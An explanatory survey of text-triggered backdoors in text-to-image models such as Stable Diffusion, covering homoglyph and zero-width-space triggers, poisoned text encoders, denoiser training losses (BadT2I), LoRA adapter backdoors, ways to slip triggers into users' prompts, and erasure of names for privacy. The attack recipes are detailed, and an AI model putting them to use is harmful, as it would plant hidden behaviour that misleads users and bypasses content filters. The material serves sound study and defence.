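# Backdoors in text-to-image models planted through text encoders and captions

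## What is a text-triggered backdoor, and how does a prompt steer an image model?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A text-triggered backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in such a model before other people use it. When the prompt contains a chosen character, word, phrase or sentence pattern (the trigger), the model draws what the attacker picked (the target). The model appears to work as before on other prompts. Most of the research on these backdoors uses Stable Diffusion, a family of image models whose weights anyone can download.

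*Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a backdoor in its text encoder, the network that turns words into numbers. If one Latin "o" in the prompt "A dog on the bench" is replaced with a Cyrillic "о", the model draws a bird on the bench instead of a dog. The two letters look the same on a screen, but a computer stores them under different codes (U+006F for the Latin letter and U+043E for the Cyrillic one). Lookalike characters such as these and the Greek omicron (U+03BF) are called homoglyphs.

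How one letter can do this is easiest to see by following the prompt through the model.

### From prompt to picture

The first step, tokenisation, cuts the prompt into pieces and gives each piece a number. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the tokeniser and text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions so that each picture and its caption get similar vectors. According to *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021), CLIP puts the text in lower case and splits it by byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from frequent strings of characters. That vocabulary has about 49,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, and other words are split into pieces. In an example from *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023), "I love diffusion"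 becomes "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". A "dog" spelled with a Cyrillic "о" doesn't match the entry for "dog", so the tokeniser builds it from other pieces. The two bench prompts therefore differ before any neural network has run.

The text encoder then turns the sequence of numbers into a sequence of vectors, called embeddings, with one for each token, one for a start marker and one for an end marker (*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, 2023). CLIP uses only the end marker's vector to compare a text with a picture, but Stable Diffusion uses the whole sequence. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, a kind of network that passes information between positions in the text, so changing a letter early in the prompt can also alter the vectors of later words.

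A network called the denoiser then makes the image. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed space, following the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An image encoder shrinks a picture to a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and an image decoder turns a latent back into a picture. Working on latents takes much less computing than working on full-size pictures.

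The denoiser learns its job from captioned images. Take an image with latent $z$ and a caption $y$, which the text encoder $T$ turns into embeddings $c = T(y)$. Training draws a random step $t$ and some random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the noise into the latent:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so $z_t$ ranges from an almost clean latent to almost pure noise. The denoiser, written $\epsilon_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its weights, receives $z_t$, $t$ and $c$ and predicts the noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

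$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The squared double bars give the squared distance between the predicted noise and the noise that was added, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over captioned images, steps and noise draws. The loss does not measure whether a caption describes its image correctly. If the training set pairs the word "dog" with pictures of cats, the denoiser with the lowest loss draws cats for "dog".

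Rombach and colleagues wrote this loss for training a text encoder and a denoiser together. Stable Diffusion instead uses a pretrained text encoder and trains only the denoiser on the loss, so the encoder can be replaced.

Inside the denoiser, the embeddings enter through cross-attention. In each such layer,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

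Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the layer's working version of the noisy latent, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. Every position in the picture gets a query (a row of $Q$), and every token gets a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The product $QK^T$ scores how well each position matches each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a manageable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. Each position then receives the weighted mix of the tokens' values. These weights can be plotted as a map for each word. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), with a cat and a bird in one picture, the map for "cat" lies over the cat and the map for "bird" over the bird. Newer models often replace the U-Net, the older type of denoiser, with a transformer and use several text encoders, which changes how much an attacker has to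 alter.

One more formula matters when the model generates a picture. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty condition $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

This is classifier-free guidance, from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which uses a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$. A single network can make both predictions because training sometimes replaces the caption with the empty condition. The guidance scale $s$ sets how strongly the prompt steers the image. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it moves the image away from what the model would generate without a prompt.

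Guidance also amplifies a trigger. Suppose the clean prompt gives embeddings $c$ and the triggered prompt gives $c'$. Subtract one guided prediction from the other at the same $z_t$, and the terms with $\varnothing$ cancel, which leaves

$$s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big)$$

At $s = 7$, guidance makes the trigger's effect on the denoiser's raw prediction seven times as large, as it does for any other change of wording. A modest change in the embeddings can therefore be enough to alter the picture.

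After the last step the image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

The denoiser receives the prompt only as vectors. An attacker can therefore leave the denoiser alone and change the step from text to vectors, so that the triggered bench prompt produces roughly the vectors of "A bird on the bench", as in the opening example. Or the attacker can leave the text encoder alone and change what the denoiser draws when it receives the trigger's vectors. Some attacks change both the encoder and the denoiser.

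### What counts as a backdoor

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences for diffusion models, put many of the published attacks into one formula. A simplified version is enough here. Let $M(y,\epsilon)$ be the picture that the unaltered model draws from prompt $y$ and starting noise $\epsilon$, and let $\hat M$ be the altered model. Write $\tau_{tr}(y)$ for the prompt with the trigger put in, and $\tau_{tar}(y)$ for the prompt rewritten to describe what the attacker wants. The attacker is after two things:

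$$\hat M(\tau_{tr}(y),\epsilon) \approx M(\tau_{tar}(y),\epsilon) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat M(y,\epsilon) \approx M(y,\epsilon)$$

In the bench example, $\tau_{tr}$ swaps one letter and $\tau_{tar}$ swaps "dog" for "bird". The first condition, which Lin and colleagues call specificity, requires the backdoor to activate when the trigger is present. The second, utility, requires the model to behave normally on clean prompts, because otherwise a user who asked for a dog would notice that something was wrong.

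Targets differ in how much of the image they change. Some attacks replace the whole scene, whatever the rest of the prompt asks for. Others swap an object, add a style such as black-and-white photography, change an action, or put a patch of pixels in a corner. If the target is a patch or one fixed picture, the attacker supplies the image directly, since no rewritten prompt would describe it exactly. If the target is an object, an effective attack also has to keep the image consistent with the rest of the prompt, which Lin and colleagues score separately.

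Triggers vary just as much. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests defences against attacks whose triggers include a zero-width space (a character that takes up no room on the screen), the Cyrillic "о", the phrases "beautiful cat" and "cool car", and the sentence "I like this photo." In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tie their trigger to a region of meaning rather than a fixed string, so differently worded prompts that mean the same thing all set it off.

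Several neighbouring problems look similar, and papers sometimes use the same words for them.

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour through its training examples, and it need not involve a trigger. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), which introduced backdoors in the text encoders of image models, gives the example of a classifier that always mistakes one breed of dog for a cat. Anyone who shows it that breed gets the wrong answer. The paper treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning. That fits the history of the field but is too narrow for image models, because an attacker can also write a backdoor directly into the weights without a poisoned data set. The distinction is also less clear when the trigger is an everyday word. Struppek and colleagues show an encoder in which the word "male" brings extra attributes with it. It was built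 as a backdoor, but many users would trigger it without an attacker's help, much as they would run into ordinary poisoning.

An adversarial prompt exploits a model that nobody has altered. For example, people have found made-up words that get unaltered models to draw particular things. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) showed that a single non-Latin lookalike in a prompt can also push an unaltered model towards cultural stereotypes, presumably because such characters mostly appeared in its training data alongside text and pictures from particular cultures. So if adding a Cyrillic letter changes the picture, that doesn't prove the model has a backdoor. Evidence would come from running the same triggered prompt through a clean copy of the model and comparing the pictures. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detection, gives the example "a phôto of a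 dog", for which the clean model draws a dog and the backdoored one draws a cat. Chen, Jeong and colleagues report that unaltered Stable Diffusion 3 had a success rate of zero on every kind of target they tried, so the Cyrillic letter alone doesn't produce their targets.

Some backdoors in diffusion models don't use text triggers. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, the two early attacks that Lin and colleagues treat as founding the field, hide the trigger in the starting noise. An attacker has to control that noise to set off the backdoor, and someone who only writes prompts normally can't. In image classifiers, the trigger is often a small patch of pixels in the input picture. The name "Pixel-Backdoor", which Zhai and colleagues give to one of their attacks, can therefore be confusing, because that attack's trigger is text and its target is pixels.

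### What the attacker controls

The attacks differ most in what the attacker must get hold of beforehand.

Struppek and colleagues assume the attacker controls the text encoder's weights. The attacker also has a clean copy of the encoder and a collection of ordinary English text, but knows nothing about the victim's image pipeline and never sees the encoder's original training data. This is enough because people who build on CLIP usually use its encoder without training it further, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive more training. Chen, Jeong and colleagues make the same assumption for models with several encoders, where the attacker may have altered only some of them.

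An attacker who controls the training process can do more. Zhai and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could get this control. A customer may hand the training job to an outside company or cloud platform that turns out to be malicious, or an attacker may train a backdoor into an existing model and release the result as a clean one for others to build on. In both cases the attacker chooses the data and the loss, but doesn't know which prompts people will later type. Although the paper's title mentions data poisoning, its method relies on control of training because it adds a term to the loss that holds the altered denoiser close to a frozen clean copy on ordinary captions. Someone who could only slip images and captions into another party's data set couldn't add that term. Direct weight edits need similar access, since the attacker must have the finished model and be able to pass on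 a changed version. The semantic attack of Chen, Jiang and colleagues, for example, rewrites the matrices that produce $K$ and $V$ in cross-attention.

An attacker who controls only training data is in the weakest position. This attacker publishes images with captions and has to hope that a model builder collects them. The builder chooses the loss, the filtering and how long to train, and the planted examples are a small part of the training data. As a precedent, Struppek and colleagues cite Carlini and Terzis, who planted backdoors in CLIP's image encoder by pairing triggered images with target texts in the training set. Their experiments required retraining CLIP in full, which took hundreds of GPU hours per model. A real attacker of this kind would leave the training to the victim but would have no say in whether it happens.

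A backdoor can also be planted in a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file of extra low-rank weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. People swap these adapters freely to get a particular style or object. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, put a backdoor into one. The user's base model can be clean, and the backdoor is present only while the adapter is loaded. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, their adapter has 28 million parameters, about 3 percent of the 860 million they count in the base model. They argue that this makes adapters a more realistic route for an attack than a compromised base model, and point out that popular adapters reach hundreds of thousands of downloads or more and that the sharing sites generally lack a dedicated check for backdoors. The argument is plausible, but it concerns the opportunity for attacks, and the download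 figures are for adapters in general, not malicious ones.

### How the trigger gets into a prompt

A backdoor does nothing until someone's prompt contains the trigger. Sometimes the attacker types it. Zhai and colleagues describe a person who wants to get pornographic images past a content filter. The prompt reads as harmless, but the trigger makes the model produce the pornographic images. In this case the user knows about the backdoor, and the attack harms the company running the service or whoever sees the images.

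An attacker who wants to surprise an innocent user has to get the trigger into the prompt some other way. People who like a picture often copy the prompt that produced it, without noticing a Cyrillic letter or a zero-width space in the text. The trigger can also come from software meant to improve prompts by adding keywords or swapping words. Struppek and colleagues name two such services from 2022 as examples, without suggesting that either was malicious, and note that an attacker could build one that quietly replaces a letter.

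Some users will type a phrase like "cool car" on their own, so the attacker doesn't have to get it into their prompts. But the attacker then can't control who activates the backdoor or when, and each accidental activation gives someone a chance to notice it. Few users will type a rare character by accident, so the attacker needs a way to get it into their prompts. The papers support these routes with arguments about how people use the tools, not with counts of incidents.

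### Three measures

The experiments in the following sections report mainly three numbers. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered prompts whose pictures a judge counts as showing the target; the judge may be a purpose-trained classifier, as in Zhai and colleagues, or a large commercial model, as in Lyu and colleagues, who use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the vector that CLIP gives a picture and the vector it gives a text, and researchers compute it against the target description to gauge the attack and against the clean prompt to gauge normal behaviour. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones through the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from them:

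$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those features, $r$ stands for real, $g$ for generated, and $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. The absolute value depends heavily on the set-up: unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 17.05 in Struppek and colleagues and 12.97 in Zhai and colleagues, both with 10,000 captions from the same collection, so an altered model's FID is only worth reading next to the clean model's figure from the same paper.

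## How does a poisoned text encoder redirect the image?

*Rickrolling the Artist*, by Struppek and colleagues (preprint 2022, ICCV 2023), introduced an attack that changes only the image model's text encoder. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a boat on a lake in a prompt containing one Cyrillic "o", and Stable Diffusion draws Rick Astley instead. The title refers to an internet prank in which a disguised link leads to a Rick Astley music video.

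### Two copies of the encoder

The attacker starts with two copies of the clean encoder, a teacher $T$ and a student $\hat T$. The attacker keeps the teacher frozen, trains the student, and later passes on the student.

Training needs captions but no pictures. For each caption $y$ in a batch $X$, the attacker makes a triggered version $\tau_{tr}(y)$ and a target text $\tau_{tar}(y)$. The student embeds the triggered version, the teacher embeds the target text, and the backdoor loss compares the results:

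$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{y \in X} d\big(T(\tau_{tar}(y)),\, \hat T(\tau_{tr}(y))\big)$$

The function $d$ measures how far apart two embeddings are. Struppek and colleagues used the negative cosine similarity, which is −1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering this loss moves the student's embedding of the triggered prompt towards a clean encoder's embedding of the attacker's text. The teacher computes that target embedding, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

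With this loss alone, the student could simply learn to send every text to the target. A utility loss prevents that. It takes a different batch $X'$ of ordinary captions and compares the two encoders on the same text:

$$L_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{y \in X'} d\big(T(y),\, \hat T(y)\big)$$

Training minimises the weighted sum

$$L = L_{\text{utility}} + \beta\, L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the backdoor counts. Struppek and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in most experiments. The lowest possible total is then −1.1, with every clean prompt exactly where it was and every triggered prompt exactly on target.

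The two aims conflict less than one might expect because a Cyrillic "о" produces tokens that English captions rarely contain. The student can respond strongly to those tokens and still encode ordinary text almost as before.

### Why the denoiser needs no change

Suppose the student matches its target perfectly, so that $\hat T(\tau_{tr}(y)) = T(\tau_{tar}(y))$. The denoiser receives the prompt only as an embedding $c$, and the triggered prompt now produces the same $c$ as the target text would with a clean encoder. The denoiser therefore predicts the same noise at every step and, from the same starting noise, produces the same picture. The target embedding is a normal input for Stable Diffusion's denoiser, which was trained with the clean encoder. For clean prompts, the utility loss keeps the embeddings almost the same as before.

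The backdoor can only produce pictures that the denoiser could already draw. If the model's builders had filtered a subject out of the training images so well that the model couldn't draw it, a backdoor aimed at that subject would fail. Struppek and colleagues mention such filtering as a possible countermeasure, but add that it is hard to do on a large data set without human supervision.

### A worked example

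The numbers in this example are invented. Let $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the student is identical to the teacher, so its similarity on clean prompts is 1.00. The triggered prompt happens to have a similarity of 0.60 to the target text. With negative cosine similarity as $d$, the total loss is

$$-1.00 + 0.1 \times (-0.60) = -1.060$$

After training, clean similarity has slipped to 0.99 and the similarity between triggered prompt and target has risen to 0.98:

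$$-0.99 + 0.1 \times (-0.98) = -1.088$$

The total loss has gone down, so training moves toward the altered encoder. Slightly lower fidelity on clean prompts raised the loss by 0.01, but the stronger backdoor lowered it by 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038.

The weight $\beta$ sets how much a better match to the target counts against damage to clean prompts. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same change would take the total from −1.0060 to −0.9998, which is worse, so the backdoor would have to be planted with less damage to clean prompts. With $\beta = 10$, even a slightly better match to the target would outweigh almost any damage to clean prompts.

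### Replacing the prompt or adding to it

Struppek and colleagues built two versions of the attack, which differ in the target text.

In the target prompt attack, the target text is one fixed sentence, such as "A white teapot", regardless of the caption. The student encoder learns to give every triggered prompt that sentence's embedding and discard the user's request. Training replaces every Latin "o" in a caption with the trigger. When someone uses the model, one replaced letter is usually enough to redirect the image, though traces of the original request sometimes survive.

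The target attribute attack keeps the caption and replaces only the word that contains the trigger. In an invented example, the caption "A castle by the sea, photo" has a Cyrillic "о" in "photo", and the target text is "A castle by the sea, black and white photo". Because every caption gets its own target text, the student has to learn to embed the marked word as the attribute in any sentence, without changing the rest of the caption's meaning. Struppek and colleagues used this version to add styles such as watercolour and pixel art, and to give people hats, glasses or moustaches. They also used whole words as triggers, remapping the names of several politicians in one encoder so that a prompt naming one person produced a picture of another.

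A weakness in the attribute attack's design is that the word containing the trigger disappears. In their style examples, Struppek and colleagues put the trigger in an extra keyword added to the prompt, so little is lost. If the trigger is in "castle" instead, the castle may be missing from the image. They also found that they couldn't force some attributes on people with a very distinctive appearance, such as the actor Steve Carell.

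Lin and colleagues later ran both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o yes-or-no questions about whether each picture contained the target and whether it still showed the other things in the prompt.

| Version | Target in this test | Target present | Rest of the prompt kept | Time to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompt attack | a cat instead of a dog | 96.8% | 5.5% | 287 seconds |
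| Target attribute attack | black-and-white photo | 96.3% | 65.9% | 543 seconds |

Each version produced its target almost every time. The target prompt attack preserved almost nothing else from the prompt, as its design would predict, so the 5.5 percent is a failure only for an attacker who wanted to change the dog and keep the scene. The attribute attack preserved about two thirds. Lin and colleagues suspect that the trigger character corrupts the word containing it, which fits the way Struppek and colleagues built the target texts. Part of the gap may also come from the different targets, because a picture can be turned black and white without conflicting with anything in the prompt, while drawing a cat conflicts with drawing a dog.

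The attribute attack is harder for users to notice. Someone who asked for a castle and got one in black and white might just try again, whereas getting a teapot would make it clear that something had gone wrong.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The original experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a single text encoder. Struppek and colleagues had not yet shown the same weakness in other models but confidently expected it. Chen, Jeong and colleagues have since tested the same losses on Stable Diffusion 3, which has three text encoders. TWIST, a later method from another group, edits an encoder's weights directly.

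Struppek and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained encoder on captions from a public data set, then tested it on captions from MS-COCO, a different collection of everyday photographs. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, while Carlini and Terzis needed hundreds of GPU hours to retrain CLIP.

Their main measure of success was a score that they adapted from Carlini and Terzis and called a z-score:

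$$z = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of triggered prompts, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average for the same prompts without the trigger, and $\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}$ is the variance of the similarities between the clean prompts. If a target prompt attack works, the encoder gives all triggered prompts nearly the same embedding, whatever they describe, so $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ is close to 1. The score doesn't suit the attribute attack, where the embeddings of triggered prompts should stay different.

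The name "z-score" is misleading because this formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. In a hypothetical case where the gap between the averages is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.08, an ordinary z-score would be about 9, while this formula gives about 109. A score of 100 therefore doesn't mean that triggered prompts lie 100 standard deviations from normal.

The table gives averages over five encoders for each altered setting. Each of the five had one target prompt backdoor with a different target.

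| Encoder | z-score | Similarity to target | Similarity on clean prompts | FID | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | Match of pictures to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.39 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.82% | 30.31 |
| $\beta = 0$ (no backdoor term) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.11% | 15.69 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 81.07 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 17.55 | 69.29% | 29.63 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ (standard attack) | 101.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.24% | 30.79 |
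| $\beta = 1$ | 99.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 | 69.03% | 31.54 |
| $\beta = 10$ | −118.71 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.75% | 32.09 |
| No utility loss | 524.93 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.21% | 29.06 |

The ImageNet-V2 column shows how accurately CLIP classifies a set of labeled photographs using the text encoder, a task that involves no image generation. CLIP embeds a short text for each class name, embeds the photograph with its image encoder, and picks the class whose text embedding is closest. Struppek and colleagues kept the image encoder clean, so any drop in accuracy comes from the altered text encoder.

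The standard attack raised the similarity to the target from 0.22 to 0.89, while accuracy fell by 0.58 percentage points and FID rose by 0.49. The backdoor may not have caused even this small amount of damage. An encoder fine-tuned the same way with $\beta = 0$, which learned no backdoor, ended with slightly worse accuracy and FID than the attacked encoder. On these measures, the damage from the backdoor is too small to separate from the effect of fine-tuning, so the trade-off was milder than the toy example suggests.

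The embedding measures are limited evidence because training optimised nearly the same quantity, similarity to the target. The last column gives a more independent measure. Struppek and colleagues put one trigger into each of 100 captions, generated the pictures, and computed their CLIP scores against the target description, multiplied here by 100. The score was 15.69 without a backdoor in the encoder and 30.79 with the standard attack. The 30.31 for the unaltered model comes from a different test, in which they entered the target descriptions directly. Triggered pictures therefore matched the target about as well as if the user had asked for it. The half-point difference means little because the two tests used different sets of target descriptions.

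The utility loss was essential. Without it, triggered prompts matched the target almost perfectly, at 0.99, but the encoder was useless for anything else, with 2.21 percent accuracy. That encoder also had by far the highest z-score in the table, so a high z-score alone doesn't show that an attack would go unnoticed. At $\beta = 10$ the encoder was nearly as broken, and the z-score varied wildly from run to run. Changing $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1 made little difference.

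FID can also mislead by improving even when the encoder no longer works as it did. At $\beta = 5$, FID fell to 16.39, better than the unaltered model's, while accuracy dropped to 65.77 percent and similarity on clean prompts to 0.90.

Most other choices mattered little. Greek, Korean and Armenian lookalikes for "o" worked as well as the Cyrillic one, and emojis worked too. Training on MS-COCO captions gave nearly the same result as training on the original set. Replacing cosine similarity with mean squared error also changed almost nothing, which is reassuring because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length and the denoiser does not. Long, elaborate target descriptions of the kind people share online gave lower similarity in embedding space, but the triggered pictures still followed them.

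Struppek and colleagues also planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character. As the number of target prompt backdoors grew, the z-score fell and ImageNet accuracy fell slightly. FID improved, which surprised them. With attribute backdoors, these measures stayed roughly level. This makes sense, since a target prompt backdoor has to override everything else in the sentence, while an attribute backdoor only has to change one word. In the sample pictures from encoders with 32 backdoors, individual triggers still produced their own targets, such as a pizza topped with corn and a rocket landing on Mars.

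### The same encoder in image search

Some image search engines also use CLIP's text encoder. They embed the user's query and return the images whose embeddings are closest to it. Struppek and colleagues took an encoder with 32 target prompt backdoors and put it, without further changes, into CLIP Retrieval, a tool that searches the LAION-5B collection of web images. They searched for "A boat on a lake, oil painting" 32 times, each time replacing an "o" with a different trigger. The searches returned images close to the target prompts.

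Such a search doesn't use a denoiser, so the backdoor can't depend on a quirk of Stable Diffusion. It moves the triggered text to another place in the space that CLIP uses for both texts and pictures, which affects any program that relies on that space. However, Struppek and colleagues demonstrated this with only one encoder and one query, and they gave no success rate.

### Erasing words

The attribute attack can also remove a word's meaning. The trigger is the unwanted word, and the target text is the caption with that word deleted or replaced by something neutral. After training, the encoder mostly ignores the word. Struppek and colleagues did this with words for nudity, and their sample images no longer showed nudity when a prompt contained those words. They suggest using the same method for violence, propaganda or people's names.

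The method removes specific words, so it can miss a prompt that implies a subject without using them. Struppek and colleagues point out that a prompt about taking a shower might still produce nudity because it contains none of the erased words. Someone using the method as a safety measure would have to list every wording that leads to the unwanted image.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, where they wanted to stop CLIP from connecting people's names with their faces. They replaced a random word in training captions with a name, turning "A boat on a lake" into "A boat Joe Biden a lake", and trained the student to embed the result as if it said "human" instead of the name. They kept the teacher, the student and both kinds of loss, and added a penalty on how far the student's weights moved from the originals.

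Hintersdorf and colleagues checked the result with an identity inference attack, which gives CLIP photographs of a person and a list of possible names (1,000 in their tests). If CLIP picks the right name, its training data very probably included that person. They chose celebrities whom the attack had identified correctly before erasure. Afterwards, it identified none of them, even when they erased 64 names at once. Similarity on clean prompts stayed above 0.99, and ImageNet-V2 accuracy fell by an average of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.68 without the penalty on the weights. Each extra name added about 0.07 seconds to the training time.

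Hintersdorf and colleagues object to the seemingly easier approach of filtering names out of prompts, because anyone distributing the model would also have to distribute the list of names, which would reveal who had asked for removal.

They also tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with three altered encoders that mapped "Joe Biden", "Adam Sandler" and "Arnold Schwarzenegger" to "person". The portraits no longer looked like the men named in the prompts, but pose and background mostly stayed similar. The test was small, with five pictures for each name.

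The limits resemble those of the nudity example. Hintersdorf and colleagues expect "Terminator" could still produce images of Schwarzenegger, because the encoder learned to redirect only his name. They suggest future work could remap a whole region of the embedding space around a name. They offer no formal guarantee that the information is gone.

Erasing faces from CLIP's image encoder proved harder because a face changes with angle, light and age, while a name keeps the same spelling. Removing 64 faces lowered ImageNet-V2 accuracy by 4.73 percentage points, even with the penalty on the weights. Accuracy at naming celebrities from photographs dropped from 53.98 to 0.24 percent, which suggests that the encoder had lost much of its ability to tell any faces apart. Removing 64 names from the text encoder had lowered this accuracy only to 52.71 percent.

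Erasure through the text encoder has a further weakness: it leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser can still draw the erased person or subject if it receives the right embedding. Anyone with the model's files can make the erased name work again by restoring the original text encoder. This kind of erasure therefore suits a service that runs the model on its own computers better than a model that people can download.

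## How do altered captions teach the image network a trigger?

An attack on the text encoder can only produce images that the denoiser can already generate. An attacker who trains the denoiser instead can teach it to generate new ones without changing the text encoder. Zhai and colleagues built such an attack, BadT2I, for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The clean encoder already gives different embeddings to a prompt with the trigger and the same prompt without it. BadT2I trains the denoiser to react to that difference. In most of the experiments the trigger was an invisible zero-width space.

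### Three targets and their losses

BadT2I's simplest target is a patch, a small fixed picture in the top left corner of every triggered image. The attacker pastes the patch onto ordinary training images and adds the trigger to their captions. If $z^p_t$ is the noisy latent of a patched image and $c_{tr}$ is the embedding of its triggered caption, the backdoor loss is

$$L_{\text{patch}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^p_t, t, c_{tr}) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

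This is the ordinary training loss applied to altered pairs. With nothing to hold it back, the denoiser might start drawing the patch for clean prompts too. Zhai and colleagues therefore add a regularisation term, which uses unaltered pairs and a frozen copy of the clean denoiser, $\hat\epsilon$:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

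The total is $\lambda L_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{reg}}$. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for all three targets, so the two terms count equally.

The style target needs no altered images at all. Take a colour photograph with the caption "a train at a station". The denoiser receives the photograph's noisy latent and the caption with the trigger. The frozen copy receives the same latent, but its caption has "black and white photo" added at the end. Training pulls the first prediction towards the second:

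$$L_{\text{style}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{tr}) - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, c_{style}) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The frozen copy acts as a teacher, as the clean encoder did in the attack by Struppek and colleagues. It can already generate black-and-white photographs, so any captioned image will do as training data. The frozen copy can't teach the patch, because no caption would make the clean model draw that particular picture in that corner.

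### An object swap on one picture

The third target replaces one object with another, for example a dog with a cat. The attacker collects captioned pictures of both animals. One cat picture might have the caption "a cat sits in an umbrella".

The attacker keeps the picture and rewrites the caption as "[trigger] a dog sits in an umbrella". Both networks then receive the same noisy latent of the cat picture. The frozen copy gets the original caption, and the denoiser in training gets the rewritten one. Writing $c_b$ for the original caption's embedding and $c_{b \to a,\,tr}$ for the rewritten one's, the loss is

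$$L_{\text{object}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^b_t, t, c_{b \to a,\,tr}) - \hat\epsilon(z^b_t, t, c_b) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The denoiser learns to respond to "[trigger] a dog" as the clean model responds to "a cat". Zhai and colleagues pair the dog pictures with their original captions in the regularisation term, so that "dog" keeps its meaning without the trigger.

This example combines the two loss terms using invented numbers and a noise prediction with one entry, although a real one has thousands. For the noisy cat picture, the frozen copy predicts 0.30 with the original caption. The denoiser starts out identical to the frozen copy, so the regularisation loss is zero. With the rewritten caption, the denoiser predicts 0.68, so the backdoor loss is $(0.68 - 0.30)^2 = 0.1444$. Half the sum of the two losses is 0.0722.

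The denoiser can reach a much lower total loss by reacting only to the trigger than by treating "dog" as "cat" in every prompt. Treating "dog" as "cat" everywhere could remove the backdoor loss, but on a clean dog picture the denoiser might then predict 0.20 where the frozen copy predicts 0.60. The regularisation loss would be $0.40^2 = 0.16$, and the total would rise to 0.08. If the denoiser instead reacts only to the trigger, predicting 0.32 for the rewritten cat caption and 0.59 for the clean dog caption, the total is 0.00025.

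If the match were perfect for every noisy latent, the triggered dog prompt would produce the same picture as the clean model would for the cat prompt from the same starting noise. This also requires the prediction for the empty condition to stay the same, because guidance uses it. Training only approximates this, and only on the latents and captions in the training set.

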